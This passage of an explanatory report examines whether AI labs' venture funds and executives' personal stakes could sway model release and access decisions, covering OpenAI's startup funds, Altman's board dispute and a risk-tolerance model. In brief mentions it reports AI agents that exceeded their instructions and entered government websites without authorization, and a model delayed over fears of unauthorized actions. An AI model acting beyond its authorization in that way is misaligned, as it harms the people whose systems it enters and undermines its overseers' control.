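GV's 2019 statement that it sought only financial returns fits this separation. An investor at GV benefits when a portfolio company grows, whichever lab's models that company uses, and would normally have no part in deciding when Google releases a model. People at Google and its AI lab, Google DeepMind, make those decisions. Alphabet's leadership oversees both the funds and the lab, so a conflict of interest could still arise there, but Alphabet is so large that a few startups would matter little to it.

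Gradient is closer to Google's work on AI. Google set it up in 2017 to invest in young AI companies and offered them advice from its engineers. Startups might learn about Google's technology this way, and the engineers might learn which problems startups run into when they use it.

Google's AI Futures Fund, launched in May 2025, offers startups early access to DeepMind's models, help from Google's experts and cloud credits. Google also invests directly in some of them. Google therefore has to decide which startups may use a model before its general release, and the fund has to work with the lab that built it. If Google delayed a model, it would hear complaints from startups it partly owns that had planned products around it. Those complaints may not reach the people who approve releases, and no public evidence shows that they have changed a decision.

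Microsoft's venture arm, M12, began in 2016 as Microsoft Ventures. It invests Microsoft's money, mostly in startups that make business software. Microsoft can also buy from these startups or sell them cloud services, so it may benefit from their growth in several ways.

M12 is probably the least important of Microsoft's links to AI startups. If OpenAI withdrew a widely used model, Microsoft could lose money as a shareholder in OpenAI, as a backer of OpenAI's first fund and as the cloud provider to some of the startups that relied on the model, but OpenAI would make that decision. Microsoft's executives decide whether to release the models it trains itself, and M12's holdings would give them at most a small extra reason to do so.

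### The arrangements compared

In the table, "control" means the power to choose the investments, and "model access" means what a startup gets beyond what any paying customer can buy.

| Arrangement | Source of money | Control | Profit | Model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Startup Fund (2021) | Microsoft and other outside investors | Ian Hathaway since 2024; Sam Altman before | Outside investors, plus any carried interest for the managers | Early access to new models, credits for Microsoft's cloud |
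| OpenAI's second fund (2026) | OpenAI, reportedly as sole investor | Not public | OpenAI, less any carried interest | Not public |
| OpenAI's rights to AMD and Cerebras shares | Chip purchases and a $1 billion loan | OpenAI | OpenAI | None; both companies are suppliers |
| Anthology Fund (2024) | Menlo Ventures | Menlo's partners; Anthropic's role is unclear | Menlo and its investors | $25,000 in credits and contact with Anthropic's staff |
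| Anthropic's direct stakes | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, in proportion to its shares | Anthropic engineers work inside the services company |
| Google's stake in Anthropic | Google | Google | Google | None; Anthropic trains its own models |
| GV and CapitalG | Alphabet | Each fund's own investors | Mainly Alphabet | No standard offer |
| Gradient | Google, at its launch in 2017 | Gradient's investors | Mainly Google | Advice from Google engineers |
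| AI Futures Fund (2025) | Google | Google | Google | Early access to DeepMind's models, expert help and cloud credits |
| M12 | Microsoft | M12's investors | Mainly Microsoft | No standard offer |

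## How could a stake in a startup change a safety decision?

A holding can affect safety only if it gives someone a reason to decide differently about a model and that person has some say in the decision. Many of the holdings at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft seem to meet only one of these conditions. For example, Menlo's partners profit from the Anthology startups but don't decide when to release Claude. Anthropic's leaders make that decision, but the Anthology Fund gives Anthropic no shares in the startups.

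### Fan and Nguyen's argument

Fan and Nguyen argue that OpenAI's first fund created a dangerous incentive. Microsoft and the other outside investors profit if the startups grow, and the startups grow by getting AI products into use. Some of those products are for medicine, law and robotics, where mistakes can do serious harm. Altman also controlled the fund until 2024, which let one person influence both how the technology was developed and how it spread. Fan and Nguyen conclude that the fund's structure rewards rapid deployment and market dominance over careful safety work.

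Their evidence covers who invested, who had control, how much money there was and which industries it went into. They don't identify any model that OpenAI released too early, or any safeguard it dropped, to benefit a portfolio company.

The argument is also missing a step, because the fund chooses startups, while OpenAI's leaders choose when to release models. Impatient investors might push the fund toward a healthcare company that cuts corners. That would be bad for patients, but it wouldn't necessarily lead OpenAI to release its next model sooner. For that to happen, the startups' interests would have to influence OpenAI's leaders. Altman's two jobs could have created that influence, although he had no financial interest in the fund, according to reporting that Fan and Nguyen cite. The second fund is a more direct link, because OpenAI reportedly owns all of it.

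A lab's startup portfolio could affect its safety decisions in at least five ways. Real events illustrate most of them, but nobody has shown that a stake changed the outcome in any of these cases.

### Delaying a release

The legal startup Harvey shows how valuable early access through OpenAI's first fund could be. In 2022 its founders, a junior lawyer and a former AI researcher, used GPT-3 to build a chatbot that answered legal questions from Reddit. They emailed it to OpenAI, which led to a meeting with the company's top executives, and the fund invested soon afterward, according to Fortune (2025). Harvey then became the first company to build on GPT-4, according to *Partnering with Harvey*, a post by Sequoia Capital, another of its investors. By early 2025 Harvey was valued at $3 billion.

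A startup with early access may promise its customers features that depend on an unreleased model. If the lab then finds a problem and holds the model back, the startup can't deliver those features. The startup will complain, and if the lab has a venture arm that owns part of the startup, it can complain to that arm.

OpenAI faced a decision like this in September 2026, when it delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company announced the delay the day before its annual developer conference, which disappointed many of the people most eager to build on the model.

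This is some evidence that OpenAI's interest in startups doesn't always outweigh safety concerns. It is weak evidence because we can't tell from these delays whether there were other releases that OpenAI should have delayed but didn't. OpenAI was also under unusually strong pressure to be careful that week. It had just paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorization, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. News reports of the delay didn't mention any effect on portfolio companies.

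Delaying a model's public release can help a company with early access, because its head start gets longer if the lab lets chosen partners keep using the model. *Harvey, which uses AI to answer legal questions, lands cash from OpenAI* reports that Harvey's competitor Casetext was working mainly with GPT-3 when the fund invested in Harvey. Every extra month before GPT-4's public release would have helped Harvey, as long as Harvey could use GPT-4 during that time.

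A lab that owns stakes in startups may be tempted to release a model too early, or to withhold it from the public but give those startups access. The second would be harder to spot because the lab would look cautious from the outside.

### Restricting a use or a customer

Some restrictions are meant to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them. Deutscher describes GPT-6 Cyber, a model OpenAI introduced in November 2026 that performs most cybersecurity tasks better than the company's main model. OpenAI's engineers used it to write 948 attacks on the Linux operating system and to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Companies that defend computer systems have good reasons to want such a model, but criminals would want it too.

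Someone at the lab has to decide which security companies qualify for access. OpenAI's first fund has invested in a few security startups. If one of them applied and its case was borderline, the person deciding could have a conflict of interest. Refusing would cost the startup sales, and approving might expose the public to a risk that the lab would not have accepted for a company it hadn't invested in.

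The closest thing to a documented case is Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, which the fund had backed. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, completed its $60 billion purchase of Anysphere on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with models and proposed November 12 as the cutoff date, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026). That gave Cursor about eleven weeks to prepare.

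Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it "cannot be confident" that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. Musk and Altman also had a long personal history. Musk had sued OpenAI for $150 billion, and the case had gone to trial earlier in the year (Reuters, *OpenAI To Cut off AI Models For Spacex-Owned Cursor*, 2026). Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor*, treats the decision to cut off Cursor as an escalation of the feud between Musk and Altman.

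The sale of Cursor to SpaceX had closed by the time OpenAI acted, and SpaceX would normally have paid OpenAI's fund for its stake, in cash or in SpaceX shares. If it paid cash, the fund no longer had money at stake. OpenAI's stated reason also had little to do with the safety of its models, and its own coding product, Codex, could gain Cursor's unhappy customers. The case shows how much a portfolio company can depend on one supplier, but not whether OpenAI would have been willing to hurt Cursor a month earlier, while the fund still held its shares.

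### Withdrawing a model

Withdrawing a model hurts startups more than delaying one, because their customers already use products that depend on it. A startup writes its instructions and tests for a particular model, and a replacement may behave differently enough to break features.

*White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the White House forced Anthropic to disable new models in June 2026 after an abrupt export ban. *Anthropic Cut Off European Users Overnight* (AI Founders, 2026), a short commentary on a Czech site for entrepreneurs, describes Anthropic ending access in Europe without notice, appeal or an exemption for paying business customers. It warns startups that rely on Claude to plan for such an event.

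The export ban left Anthropic little choice, so its investments could hardly have affected the outcome. A voluntary withdrawal on safety grounds could do similar damage, but the lab would then have to weigh that damage against the safety risk.

Fan and Nguyen think funds like these make startups more dependent on one lab. A startup in the Anthology Fund might find that a competitor's model works better but hesitate to switch because of its relationship with Anthropic. They also think the fund may favor founders willing to commit to Claude over founders with stronger businesses. If they are right, a withdrawal would do more damage than in a portfolio of startups that had chosen their models freely, because fewer of the fund's startups would have a second supplier ready.

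Harvey is a counterexample. *Anthropic, Google score win by nabbing OpenAI-backed Harvey as a user* reports that Harvey relied strictly on OpenAI's models at first but later added models from Anthropic and Google. It kept using OpenAI's models, but it could now presumably shift much of its work to another lab if OpenAI withdrew one. OpenAI would therefore have less reason to worry about Harvey when deciding whether to withdraw a model. But Harvey is one of the fund's most successful companies, and a smaller startup might not have the staff to keep three labs' models working.

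### Pressure from the people who run the fund

Brad Lightcap was both a senior OpenAI executive and the manager of OpenAI's fund when it invested in Harvey. Ian Hathaway, who now runs the fund, invested in Harvey, Cursor, Speak and Ambience, according to The Decoder.

Fund managers can affect releases without having authority over them. They can ask for early access for a startup about to launch a product, or for an exemption from a new restriction, and each request may be reasonable on its own. A manager who receives carried interest has a personal reason to keep asking. Staff who handle the requests may find it harder to refuse a colleague than an ordinary customer, especially if that colleague is close to the chief executive. There is no public evidence that Lightcap or Hathaway sought such special treatment at the expense of safety.

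The choice of manager for the second fund could therefore matter. The Information's Kate Clark suspected that Altman would recruit an independent investor he had done deals with, or someone from Y Combinator, the startup program he once led. Such a person could probably get Altman's attention more easily than a stranger, which might help the startups but make it harder for anyone to withhold a model.

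### Opposing rules that would burden the portfolio

A lab can also affect safety by lobbying. Suppose a government proposed costly tests for AI tools that help doctors write up their notes. The rule might not apply to OpenAI, but it would apply to companies like Ambience, which sells to healthcare providers. A lab with a stake in such a company would have a reason to oppose the rule.

Nobody appears to have documented a lab doing this for its portfolio. It would be hard to prove, because labs usually have reasons of their own to oppose a rule that makes AI products more expensive. By September 2026, Altman had joined others in the industry in calling for a slowdown, as Beaumont reports, even though a slowdown would hold back both the labs and startups waiting for better models.

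A lab and its portfolio companies can also want opposite liability rules. If an AI legal assistant invents a court case and a client loses money, either the startup that sold the assistant or the lab that trained the model could have to pay. A lab that owns 5 percent of the startup would much prefer that the startup pay, because the lab would then bear only 5 percent of the cost through its shares. On questions of liability, the lab's own interests would therefore usually outweigh its interest in the portfolio.

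### A simple model of a release decision

A little algebra helps to show when a portfolio could matter. Imagine a lab that cares only about its own money and is deciding whether to release a model now or wait. This is an illustration, and no lab is known to decide this way. Let:

- B be the lab's own gain from releasing now;
- P be the gain to the companies in its portfolio;
- s be the lab's share of that gain;
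- p be the chance that the release causes serious harm;
- L be the loss the lab would bear if it did.

Releasing now pays when

B + sP > pL

Dividing both sides by L gives the highest risk the lab would tolerate, which is (B + sP)/L.

Suppose the lab would gain $1 billion by releasing now and would lose $50 billion in a disaster. With no portfolio, it would tolerate a disaster risk of up to 2 percent. Now suppose it also owns all of a $400 million fund, and the release would raise the fund's value by 10 percent. That adds $40 million to the lab's gain and raises the risk it would tolerate to 2.08 percent.

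The portfolio would change the decision only if the true risk lay between those two figures. If the risks of different releases were spread evenly between zero and 10 percent, that would happen in fewer than one release in a hundred.

The proportional increase in tolerated risk depends on the ratio of sP to B, regardless of L. A portfolio gain equal to 4 percent of the lab's own gain raises the tolerated risk by 4 percent, whether a disaster would cost $50 billion or $500 billion.

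In some decisions B is small. A lab deciding whether to exempt a security startup from a restriction might gain only $10 million directly, but another $40 million through its stake in the startup. With L still at $50 billion, the stake would raise the tolerated risk fivefold, from 0.02 percent to 0.10 percent. Conflicts of interest may therefore matter more in minor decisions about access than in major model releases, even though the releases get most of the attention. Minor decisions are also less likely to reach the board.

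The first OpenAI fund and the Anthology Fund add little or nothing to this calculation, because s is zero or close to zero for both. The startups still buy access to the labs' models, but those sales are counted in B, along with sales to other customers.

The model leaves out three things. The first is harm that the lab would not pay for. If the public bore another $450 billion of damage, a lab that counted the full $500 billion would accept a risk of only 0.2 percent for the same $1 billion. It would also have to count the public's gains from the release, which could raise that figure. The gap between 2.00 percent and 0.2 percent comes from the lab's ordinary business, not from venture capital, and is far larger than the 0.08 percentage points that the portfolio adds.

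A disaster could also damage the portfolio. If it wiped out the whole $400 million fund, the lab would lose $50.4 billion in total, and the risk it would tolerate would fall from 2.08 to 2.06 percent.

The most serious problem with the model is that it treats p as known. In practice, p has to be estimated from incomplete tests, and no one can tell a risk of 2.00 percent from one of 2.08 percent. If someone with a stake in the outcome unknowingly estimates a 3 percent risk at 2 percent, the error is more than ten times the effect in the example. We can look to research on other professions to see how easily money sways judgment in this way.

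### The portfolio next to the lab's own business

OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $6.7 billion, according to the newsletter StrictlyVC, or about $74 million a day. The second fund's $400 million is about 0.03 percent of OpenAI's valuation and about five days of revenue. The 10 percent gain in the example, $40 million, is about 13 hours of revenue.

Even this probably overstates the fund's importance, since OpenAI is growing. By the end of September its sales were running at $50 billion a year, according to figures Deutscher relays. At that rate OpenAI would take in $400 million in less than three days.

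OpenAI also has much stronger financial reasons to release a model early than its stakes in startups. It had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter, losing as much as the whole fund every three days, and Anthropic overtook it in quarterly sales for the first time. It has committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centers and plans to sell shares to the public in 2027.

This is a good argument against treating the fund as a major cause of unsafe releases, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's incentives are healthy. The portfolio looks small partly because the other pressures are so large.

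Portfolio companies may have influence out of proportion to their value, because their founders know the lab's executives and can describe in detail how a delay would hurt their companies. The people a dangerous model might harm usually have no such access. Nobody knows how much this access matters. Important customers would also have it, even if the lab had no stake in them.

OpenAI's rights to AMD shares involve much larger sums. If a long pause in training delayed a tranche worth $16 billion by a year, and OpenAI could otherwise have earned 10 percent on the money, the delay would cost it $1.6 billion. Added to the $1 billion in the example, that would raise the tolerated risk from 2.0 to 5.2 percent. However, few safety decisions would delay chip purchases by close to a year.

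### Why one person's incentive can be much larger

Once a fund has earned back what it invested, a manager on the classic terms receives $8 million in carried interest from a further gain of $40 million. OpenAI takes in $8 million of revenue in less than three hours, but for most people it would be the largest payment of their lives.

The manager also bears very little of the loss. Suppose that in a disaster the manager would lose a job and future earnings worth $20 million. Going by money alone, the manager would favor releasing the model at any risk below 40 percent ($8 million divided by $20 million), while the lab would favor release only below 2.08 percent. The $20 million is invented, but any realistic figure would be tiny compared with the lab's $50 billion.

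Two things make this less alarming. First, the manager normally can't release a model and can only try to persuade the people who do. Second, carried interest usually takes years to arrive, because the manager is paid when the fund sells its stakes at a profit. Having a model six weeks earlier will seldom make much difference to what a buyer pays for a startup five years later, though it would matter more if a sale or a new funding round were close.

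The pay terms for the people who have run OpenAI's funds, and those on offer for the second fund, do not appear to be public. If OpenAI follows most large companies with venture arms, it won't pay carried interest. But it wants an established investor and, judging by what such people usually earn elsewhere, may have to offer carried interest to attract one.

Executives can also have interests outside their lab's funds. Fortune reported that Altman's venture firm, Hydrazine Capital, launched its fourth fund in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's launch. The head of a venture firm normally shares in its profits, so Altman would have a personal financial interest in any startup the fund backed that was built on OpenAI's models, even though the stake wouldn't appear in OpenAI's portfolio.

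Other senior staff can have such stakes too. According to Harvey, its first investors included Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior AI researchers, who invested as an individual. Harvey later became a customer for Google's models. There is no evidence that Dean's stake affected a decision at Google, but a register of Google's corporate investments would not have included his stake.

### Effects that work in the other direction

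P has been positive so far, meaning that a release helps the portfolio, but it can also be negative. Harvey's founders have called OpenAI "indirectly" their biggest competitor, because Harvey has to offer lawyers much more than OpenAI's general products do, according to *Harvey's founders say OpenAI is 'indirectly' its biggest competitor*. A better model from OpenAI improves Harvey's product, but it also gives law firms a reason to wonder whether ChatGPT is good enough. If a release cost the lab's portfolio $40 million instead of adding that amount, the tolerated risk in the example would fall from 2.00 to 1.92 percent.

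OpenAI's fund has still kept adding to its stake in Harvey, so its managers must expect Harvey to do well even with OpenAI as a competitor. It is hard to say whether a typical release helps or hurts the portfolio as a whole, and the effect probably varies by model. A model that is cheaper to run helps nearly every startup that buys it. A new OpenAI product for lawyers would help most startups in the portfolio very little and would not help Harvey at all.

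Unreliable models also hurt startups. Lawyers who use general AI tools for research get uneven results, and courts have caught made-up citations in filings. Harvey sells to some of the world's largest law firms and could lose contracts worth millions of dollars if a model invents cases. A medical startup could also lose business if its software leaves a drug out of a patient's record. These companies may prefer to wait for a more reliable model.

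Portfolio companies are also cautious about some of the problems that worry safety researchers. OpenAI was concerned that GPT-6.1 Astra might take unauthorized actions. A law firm would strongly object to an assistant that opened another client's confidential files to finish a task. If the lab's leaders listened to portfolio companies about this risk, its stakes in those companies would make the leaders more careful.

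But startups mainly care about harm to their own customers. A model could draft contracts reliably for Harvey and also help someone design a biological weapon. Harvey would have no commercial reason to want the model withdrawn unless the scandal spread to every company that used it. Portfolio companies therefore restrain labs least on harms to outsiders, which include the most severe risks in the labs' own safety frameworks.

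Stakes in rival labs could also encourage caution, and we can use the model to estimate how much. Suppose that releasing an AI model now would add $1 billion to Google's own business. If half of that came from customers who would otherwise have increased Anthropic's value by $500 million, Google would miss out on $68.5 million through its 13.7 percent stake in Anthropic. Its net gain would be $931.5 million, and with L at $50 billion, the tolerated risk would fall from 2.00 to 1.86 percent. That change is larger than the one from the startup portfolio in the earlier example, and it is in the safer direction.

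Investors who own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic have a similar reason to tolerate a delay at one of them, but they still gain when both release new models quickly and sell more. No study seems to have tested which effect is stronger among AI labs.

Ties between rivals can also attract antitrust investigators, because companies that compete less may charge more. According to a report relayed by StrictlyVC, the US Justice Department has spent nearly a year investigating the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose partners sit on the boards of two competing data companies, Databricks and Fivetran. Another Databricks investor says the two were not rivals when the firm invested. Board seats raise more concern than shares alone, because directors see far more of a company's confidential plans. Google's shares in Anthropic generally carry no votes, but having votes would not change its financial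 reason to compete a little less hard.

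## What did the dispute over control of OpenAI's fund show?

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but he returned as chief executive within days. One of the directors' complaints was that Altman legally controlled OpenAI's first venture fund and hadn't told them. The dispute over the fund is the best-documented case of a lab's venture fund causing trouble for the board that oversaw safety. There is good evidence that the directors lacked information about the fund. There is little evidence that Altman stood to make money from it, and none that it changed a safety decision.

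### Why the fund was in Altman's name

Altman once called the fund a "corporate venture fund", but neither OpenAI nor its nonprofit owned it. Federal securities filings showed that Altman legally owned it, according to Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024). He had also raised the money and made the investment decisions, according to Inquirer Business' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman’s ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024).

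"Owned" is slightly misleading here. As general partner, Altman controlled the outside investors' money, but a general partner can control a fund without having any claim on its profits, because the fund can pay the carried interest to someone else.

OpenAI told Axios that it had wanted to start the fund quickly and that, given the company's structure, the easiest way was "to put it in Sam's name". Altman gave a fuller explanation in May 2026, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and that giving the post to any of the others would have had "adverse tax consequences" (Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, 2026).

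Both explanations could be true, since avoiding a tax problem would also have saved time. OpenAI says it always meant the arrangement to be temporary, but it lasted more than two years. Neither explanation accounts for why Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund since 2021, didn't take over until March 2024.

### If Altman had stayed fired

For a few days in November 2023, Sam Altman was the legal owner of OpenAI's venture fund even though OpenAI had just dismissed him. The board could end his job as chief executive, but he controlled the fund through a partnership in which OpenAI had no stake. He could presumably have kept the fund unless a contract obliged him to hand it over. Axios asked whether such a contract existed and got no answer.

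The Monday after OpenAI dismissed Altman, Microsoft announced that it had hired him to lead an AI group. If he had taken the job and OpenAI had no right to take control of the fund, a Microsoft employee would have controlled a fund that bore OpenAI's name and held stakes in startups with early access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could have ended the early access and objected to the use of its name, but the startups would have suffered most from that. It could not have sold the fund's stakes or stopped Altman from investing any money left in the fund. The limited partners might have been able to remove him, depending on their agreement, but one of them was Microsoft.

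Some directors had already feared that Altman was using the fund "to skirt accountability" to the nonprofit, according to a New York Times report quoted in the newsletter Non-GAAP. In February 2024 OpenAI told Axios that it might need to re-examine its governance before changing the fund, and that its priority was to establish a new board. Hathaway took over about six weeks later.

### What the directors knew

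Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, was one of the four directors who voted to fire Altman. "Sam didn't inform the board that he owned the OpenAI startup fund," she said on The TED AI Show (*What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, 2024). She added that he had constantly claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company.

In the summer of 2023, one director learned by chance of a problem with where the fund's money was going, according to Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed dozens of insiders for a book on Altman. The board took months to find out that Altman owned the fund, according to Al-Sibai in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. That summer, Altman told The Information that his approach to conflicts of interest was to avoid direct ones and "disclose everything", as Mathews recounts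 in *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan* (2023).

Toner complained that Altman hadn't told the board about the arrangement. OpenAI replied that it was temporary and "involved no personal investment or financial interest from Sam", according to Quartz. That may be true, but it doesn't contradict Toner's complaint.

A better defense is that the information was public. According to Non-GAAP, a May 2023 securities filing named Altman as manager of the fund's general partner, so a director who checked could have found it. But directors don't normally search securities filings to learn what their chief executive controls, and Toner described the chief executive as the board's "main source of information about the company".

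At the trial, Musk's lawyer named four witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them, according to The Mendocino Voice. Three were former board members: Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, who had also been OpenAI's chief scientist. The fourth was Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer. Altman disagreed with them, and said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with the board. The witnesses' accusations covered much more than the fund, so they support Toner's general picture of Altman better than her claim about the fund.

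### Whether Altman stood to gain

Altman testified that he never received any money from the fund. His testimony alone doesn't rule out later payments, because carried interest is often paid years later. OpenAI said he had no financial interest in the fund, which would also rule out later payments. No published evidence contradicts either statement, but the partnership agreement, which would settle the matter, doesn't appear to be public.

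A general partner on ordinary terms would have had $30 million at stake on paper. The fund's reported assets of $325 million were $150 million more than its investors had committed, and the usual carried interest is 20 percent of the gain. The $30 million would have added about 1 percent to Altman's holdings, which The Wall Street Journal put at no less than $2.8 billion in 2024, according to Quartz.

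Control of a fund can be valuable even without a share of the profits. The general partner chooses which founders get money and, in this case, early access to OpenAI's models. Altman was also raising money for his own venture firm, Hydrazine Capital. The University of Michigan's endowment, an investor in both OpenAI and its fund, put $75 million into Hydrazine's fourth fund in 2023 and was its only outside investor, according to Mathews. The endowment said it had a long-standing relationship with Altman, and nothing suggests that the OpenAI fund helped him get the money. But because the same investor backed him at OpenAI, its fund and Hydrazine, an outsider would struggle to tell which role was benefiting him.

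### Whether a safety decision changed

Some of the directors' other complaints did concern safety. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Microsoft also ran a GPT-4 test in India without the committee's approval, and Altman didn't tell the directors about it, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's reporting. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI #12* that Altman reportedly told Murati the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, could skip the joint safety review, and that OpenAI's head lawyer denied saying so.

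None of these accounts connects the fund to what happened or mentions a portfolio company that needed the GPT-4 enhancements or was waiting for GPT-4 Turbo. Microsoft had invested in the fund, but in India it was testing its own chatbot and would have wanted to do that even if the fund had never existed.

Mowshowitz argues that the board fired Altman for dishonesty and for mistreating staff, and that his allies invented the story that people worried about AI safety had staged a coup. According to OpenAI, an independent investigation after the firing found no wrongdoing by Altman on product safety or the company's finances. This account deserves limited weight because it is the company's own summary.

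Later evidence suggests that OpenAI's board can hold back a model. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, testified at the trial that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that has criticized the nonprofit's oversight of OpenAI, calls this encouraging but notes that few details are available about when and why the committee acted. Without those details, it is impossible to tell whether any portfolio company was waiting for the models.

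The fund could still have affected safety by damaging the directors' trust in Altman. Toner said all four directors who fired him had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". They depended on him for information about safety reviews as well as the fund. A director who learns of an undisclosed interest has reason to doubt the chief executive's other reports, even if the chief executive never made money from it.

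### Altman's own investments

Altman has far more money in companies that deal with OpenAI than he could have made from the fund. Jin and Clark (2026) report in *Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line* that he built up stakes in hundreds of startups, some of which have since signed lucrative deals with OpenAI. OpenAI paid him only $66,000 in 2024. He holds no OpenAI shares directly, but he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through the startup program Y Combinator (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

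Boards of public companies typically bar top executives from taking large outside stakes and pay them partly in company shares, so that they gain when the company does. Altman, by contrast, had no OpenAI shares. This made him a convenient owner for the fund, but it also means that much of his fortune depends on other companies.

Altman's largest known stake is in Helion, which is trying to generate electricity by nuclear fusion. He has been a shareholder since 2014 and invested $375 million in 2021. He chaired its board until recently, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). A document shown to jurors valued his stake at $1.7 billion, according to World Auto Forum's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman denies betraying Elon Musk*.

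Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion. The House Oversight Committee (2026), citing Jin and Clark's report, wrote that the deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. If the $1.7 billion figure for Altman's stake was based on Helion's earlier valuation of $5.4 billion, the deal would have raised the stake's value on paper by more than $9 billion, to about $11 billion.

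OpenAI refused to invest, according to Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026), a blog summary of the same report. But it obtained the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of electricity from Helion by 2035, and Helion used that deal to attract other investors. That is more than eight times the six gigawatts in OpenAI's AMD deal, and Helion was not yet selling power to anyone. In June 2026 Thrive Capital, a major investor in OpenAI, bought into Helion at a valuation of $15.5 billion. That made Altman's stake worth at least $4.1 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a sensational Chinese article that draws on another Wall Street Journal investigation.

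Altman testified that he recuses himself from deals between OpenAI and companies in which he has an interest, and lets the companies' boards decide. Recusal kept him out of the final decision on Helion but did not stop him from proposing the investment. Some employees stayed out of a Slack channel set up to discuss the investment because they feared their messages might end up in court. According to the House Oversight Committee, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, owns part of Altman's family fund and stakes in two startups that Altman backed. If Brockman takes part in a decision after Altman steps aside, it may still involve someone who profits from Altman's investments. OpenAI still turned down the Helion investment, which is some evidence that its process can work.

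Helion has little direct connection to decisions about models, but the chipmaker Cerebras has a stronger one. Altman has been an investor in Cerebras for nearly a decade, and the value of his stake rose more than sixfold in about six months from December 2025, according to Wallstreetcn. If a long pause in training cut OpenAI's chip orders, Altman's shares could lose value along with OpenAI's warrants. The rise in value makes this a real conflict of interest, but no published evidence shows that it has influenced a decision to train or pause.

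Altman also has a stake in Retro Biosciences, a company working on aging, which was worth $258 million in December 2025. Retro became an OpenAI partner soon after he invested. If it relies on OpenAI's models, a restriction on their biological uses could slow its research. Another of his companies, Merge Labs, works on connecting brains to computers. OpenAI has begun engaging with some of the technologies in his wider portfolio, according to Arbiterz's *Sam Altman’s Private Investments Spark Conflict of Interest Concerns*.

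Altman's stake in a startup doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will help it. He invested in the chip startup Rain AI in 2018, and the next year OpenAI signed a nonbinding letter of intent to buy $51 million of its chips. OpenAI never bought any, because the deal depended on a successful chip trial. When Rain later failed to find a buyer and lost almost all its staff, OpenAI looked at the company but bought only some of its patents, according to The Information. The letter may still have helped Rain for a while, since a large prospective customer can impress investors. It is also easier to refuse chips that haven't passed a trial than a working product.

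The number of overlaps is also weaker evidence of favoritism than it seems. Wallstreetcn reports that The Wall Street Journal identified more than 80 companies in Altman's portfolio and found that at least 10 had deals with OpenAI or were discussing them. OpenAI buys so much computing power, energy and software that anyone with 80 technology investments would probably own part of one or two of its suppliers. Altman's $600 million stake in the payments company Stripe, which jurors also heard about, may be such an overlap.

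In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee asked OpenAI for its conflict-of-interest policies and for a briefing on the audit committee its new board had set up. The inquiry concerns whether executives use charitable money to inflate the value of companies they own. Six Republican state attorneys general have also urged the SEC to investigate Altman's holdings, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. They fear losses for pension funds and small investors once OpenAI goes public.

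The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed the claims in Musk's lawsuit, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Musk had accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's original purpose, so the verdict did not settle whether any of Altman's deals was improper. The trial was also a poor place to learn whether Altman's investments had affected safety. Lopatto and Field reported that the judge warned Musk's lawyers about contempt of court when they asked to question witnesses about the dangers of AI.

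## What is known about conflicts of interest among other investors and professionals?

No study appears to have measured whether a lab's venture investments affect its safety decisions. Such a study would be hard to do because only a few labs train the most capable models, and outsiders rarely learn which decisions were close. A researcher would also need to know which portfolio companies were waiting for a model.

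The nearest evidence comes from other companies' venture arms and from stock analysts. Both groups have made thousands of recorded decisions, which can be checked against later share prices and company sales. Venture arms are more like the labs' own funds, but the studies of them cover investment results, not safety. Analysts are in some ways closer to the problem, because their employers can profit from the companies they are supposed to judge honestly.

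### Companies do best with startups close to their own business

*The Determinants of Corporate Venture Capital Success* (Gompers and Lerner, 2000) examined 32,364 investments in startups between 1983 and 1994. About 6 percent came from corporate funds and just over half from independent venture firms. The study checked which startups had gone public by spring 1998, since venture investors make most of their money when startups go public.

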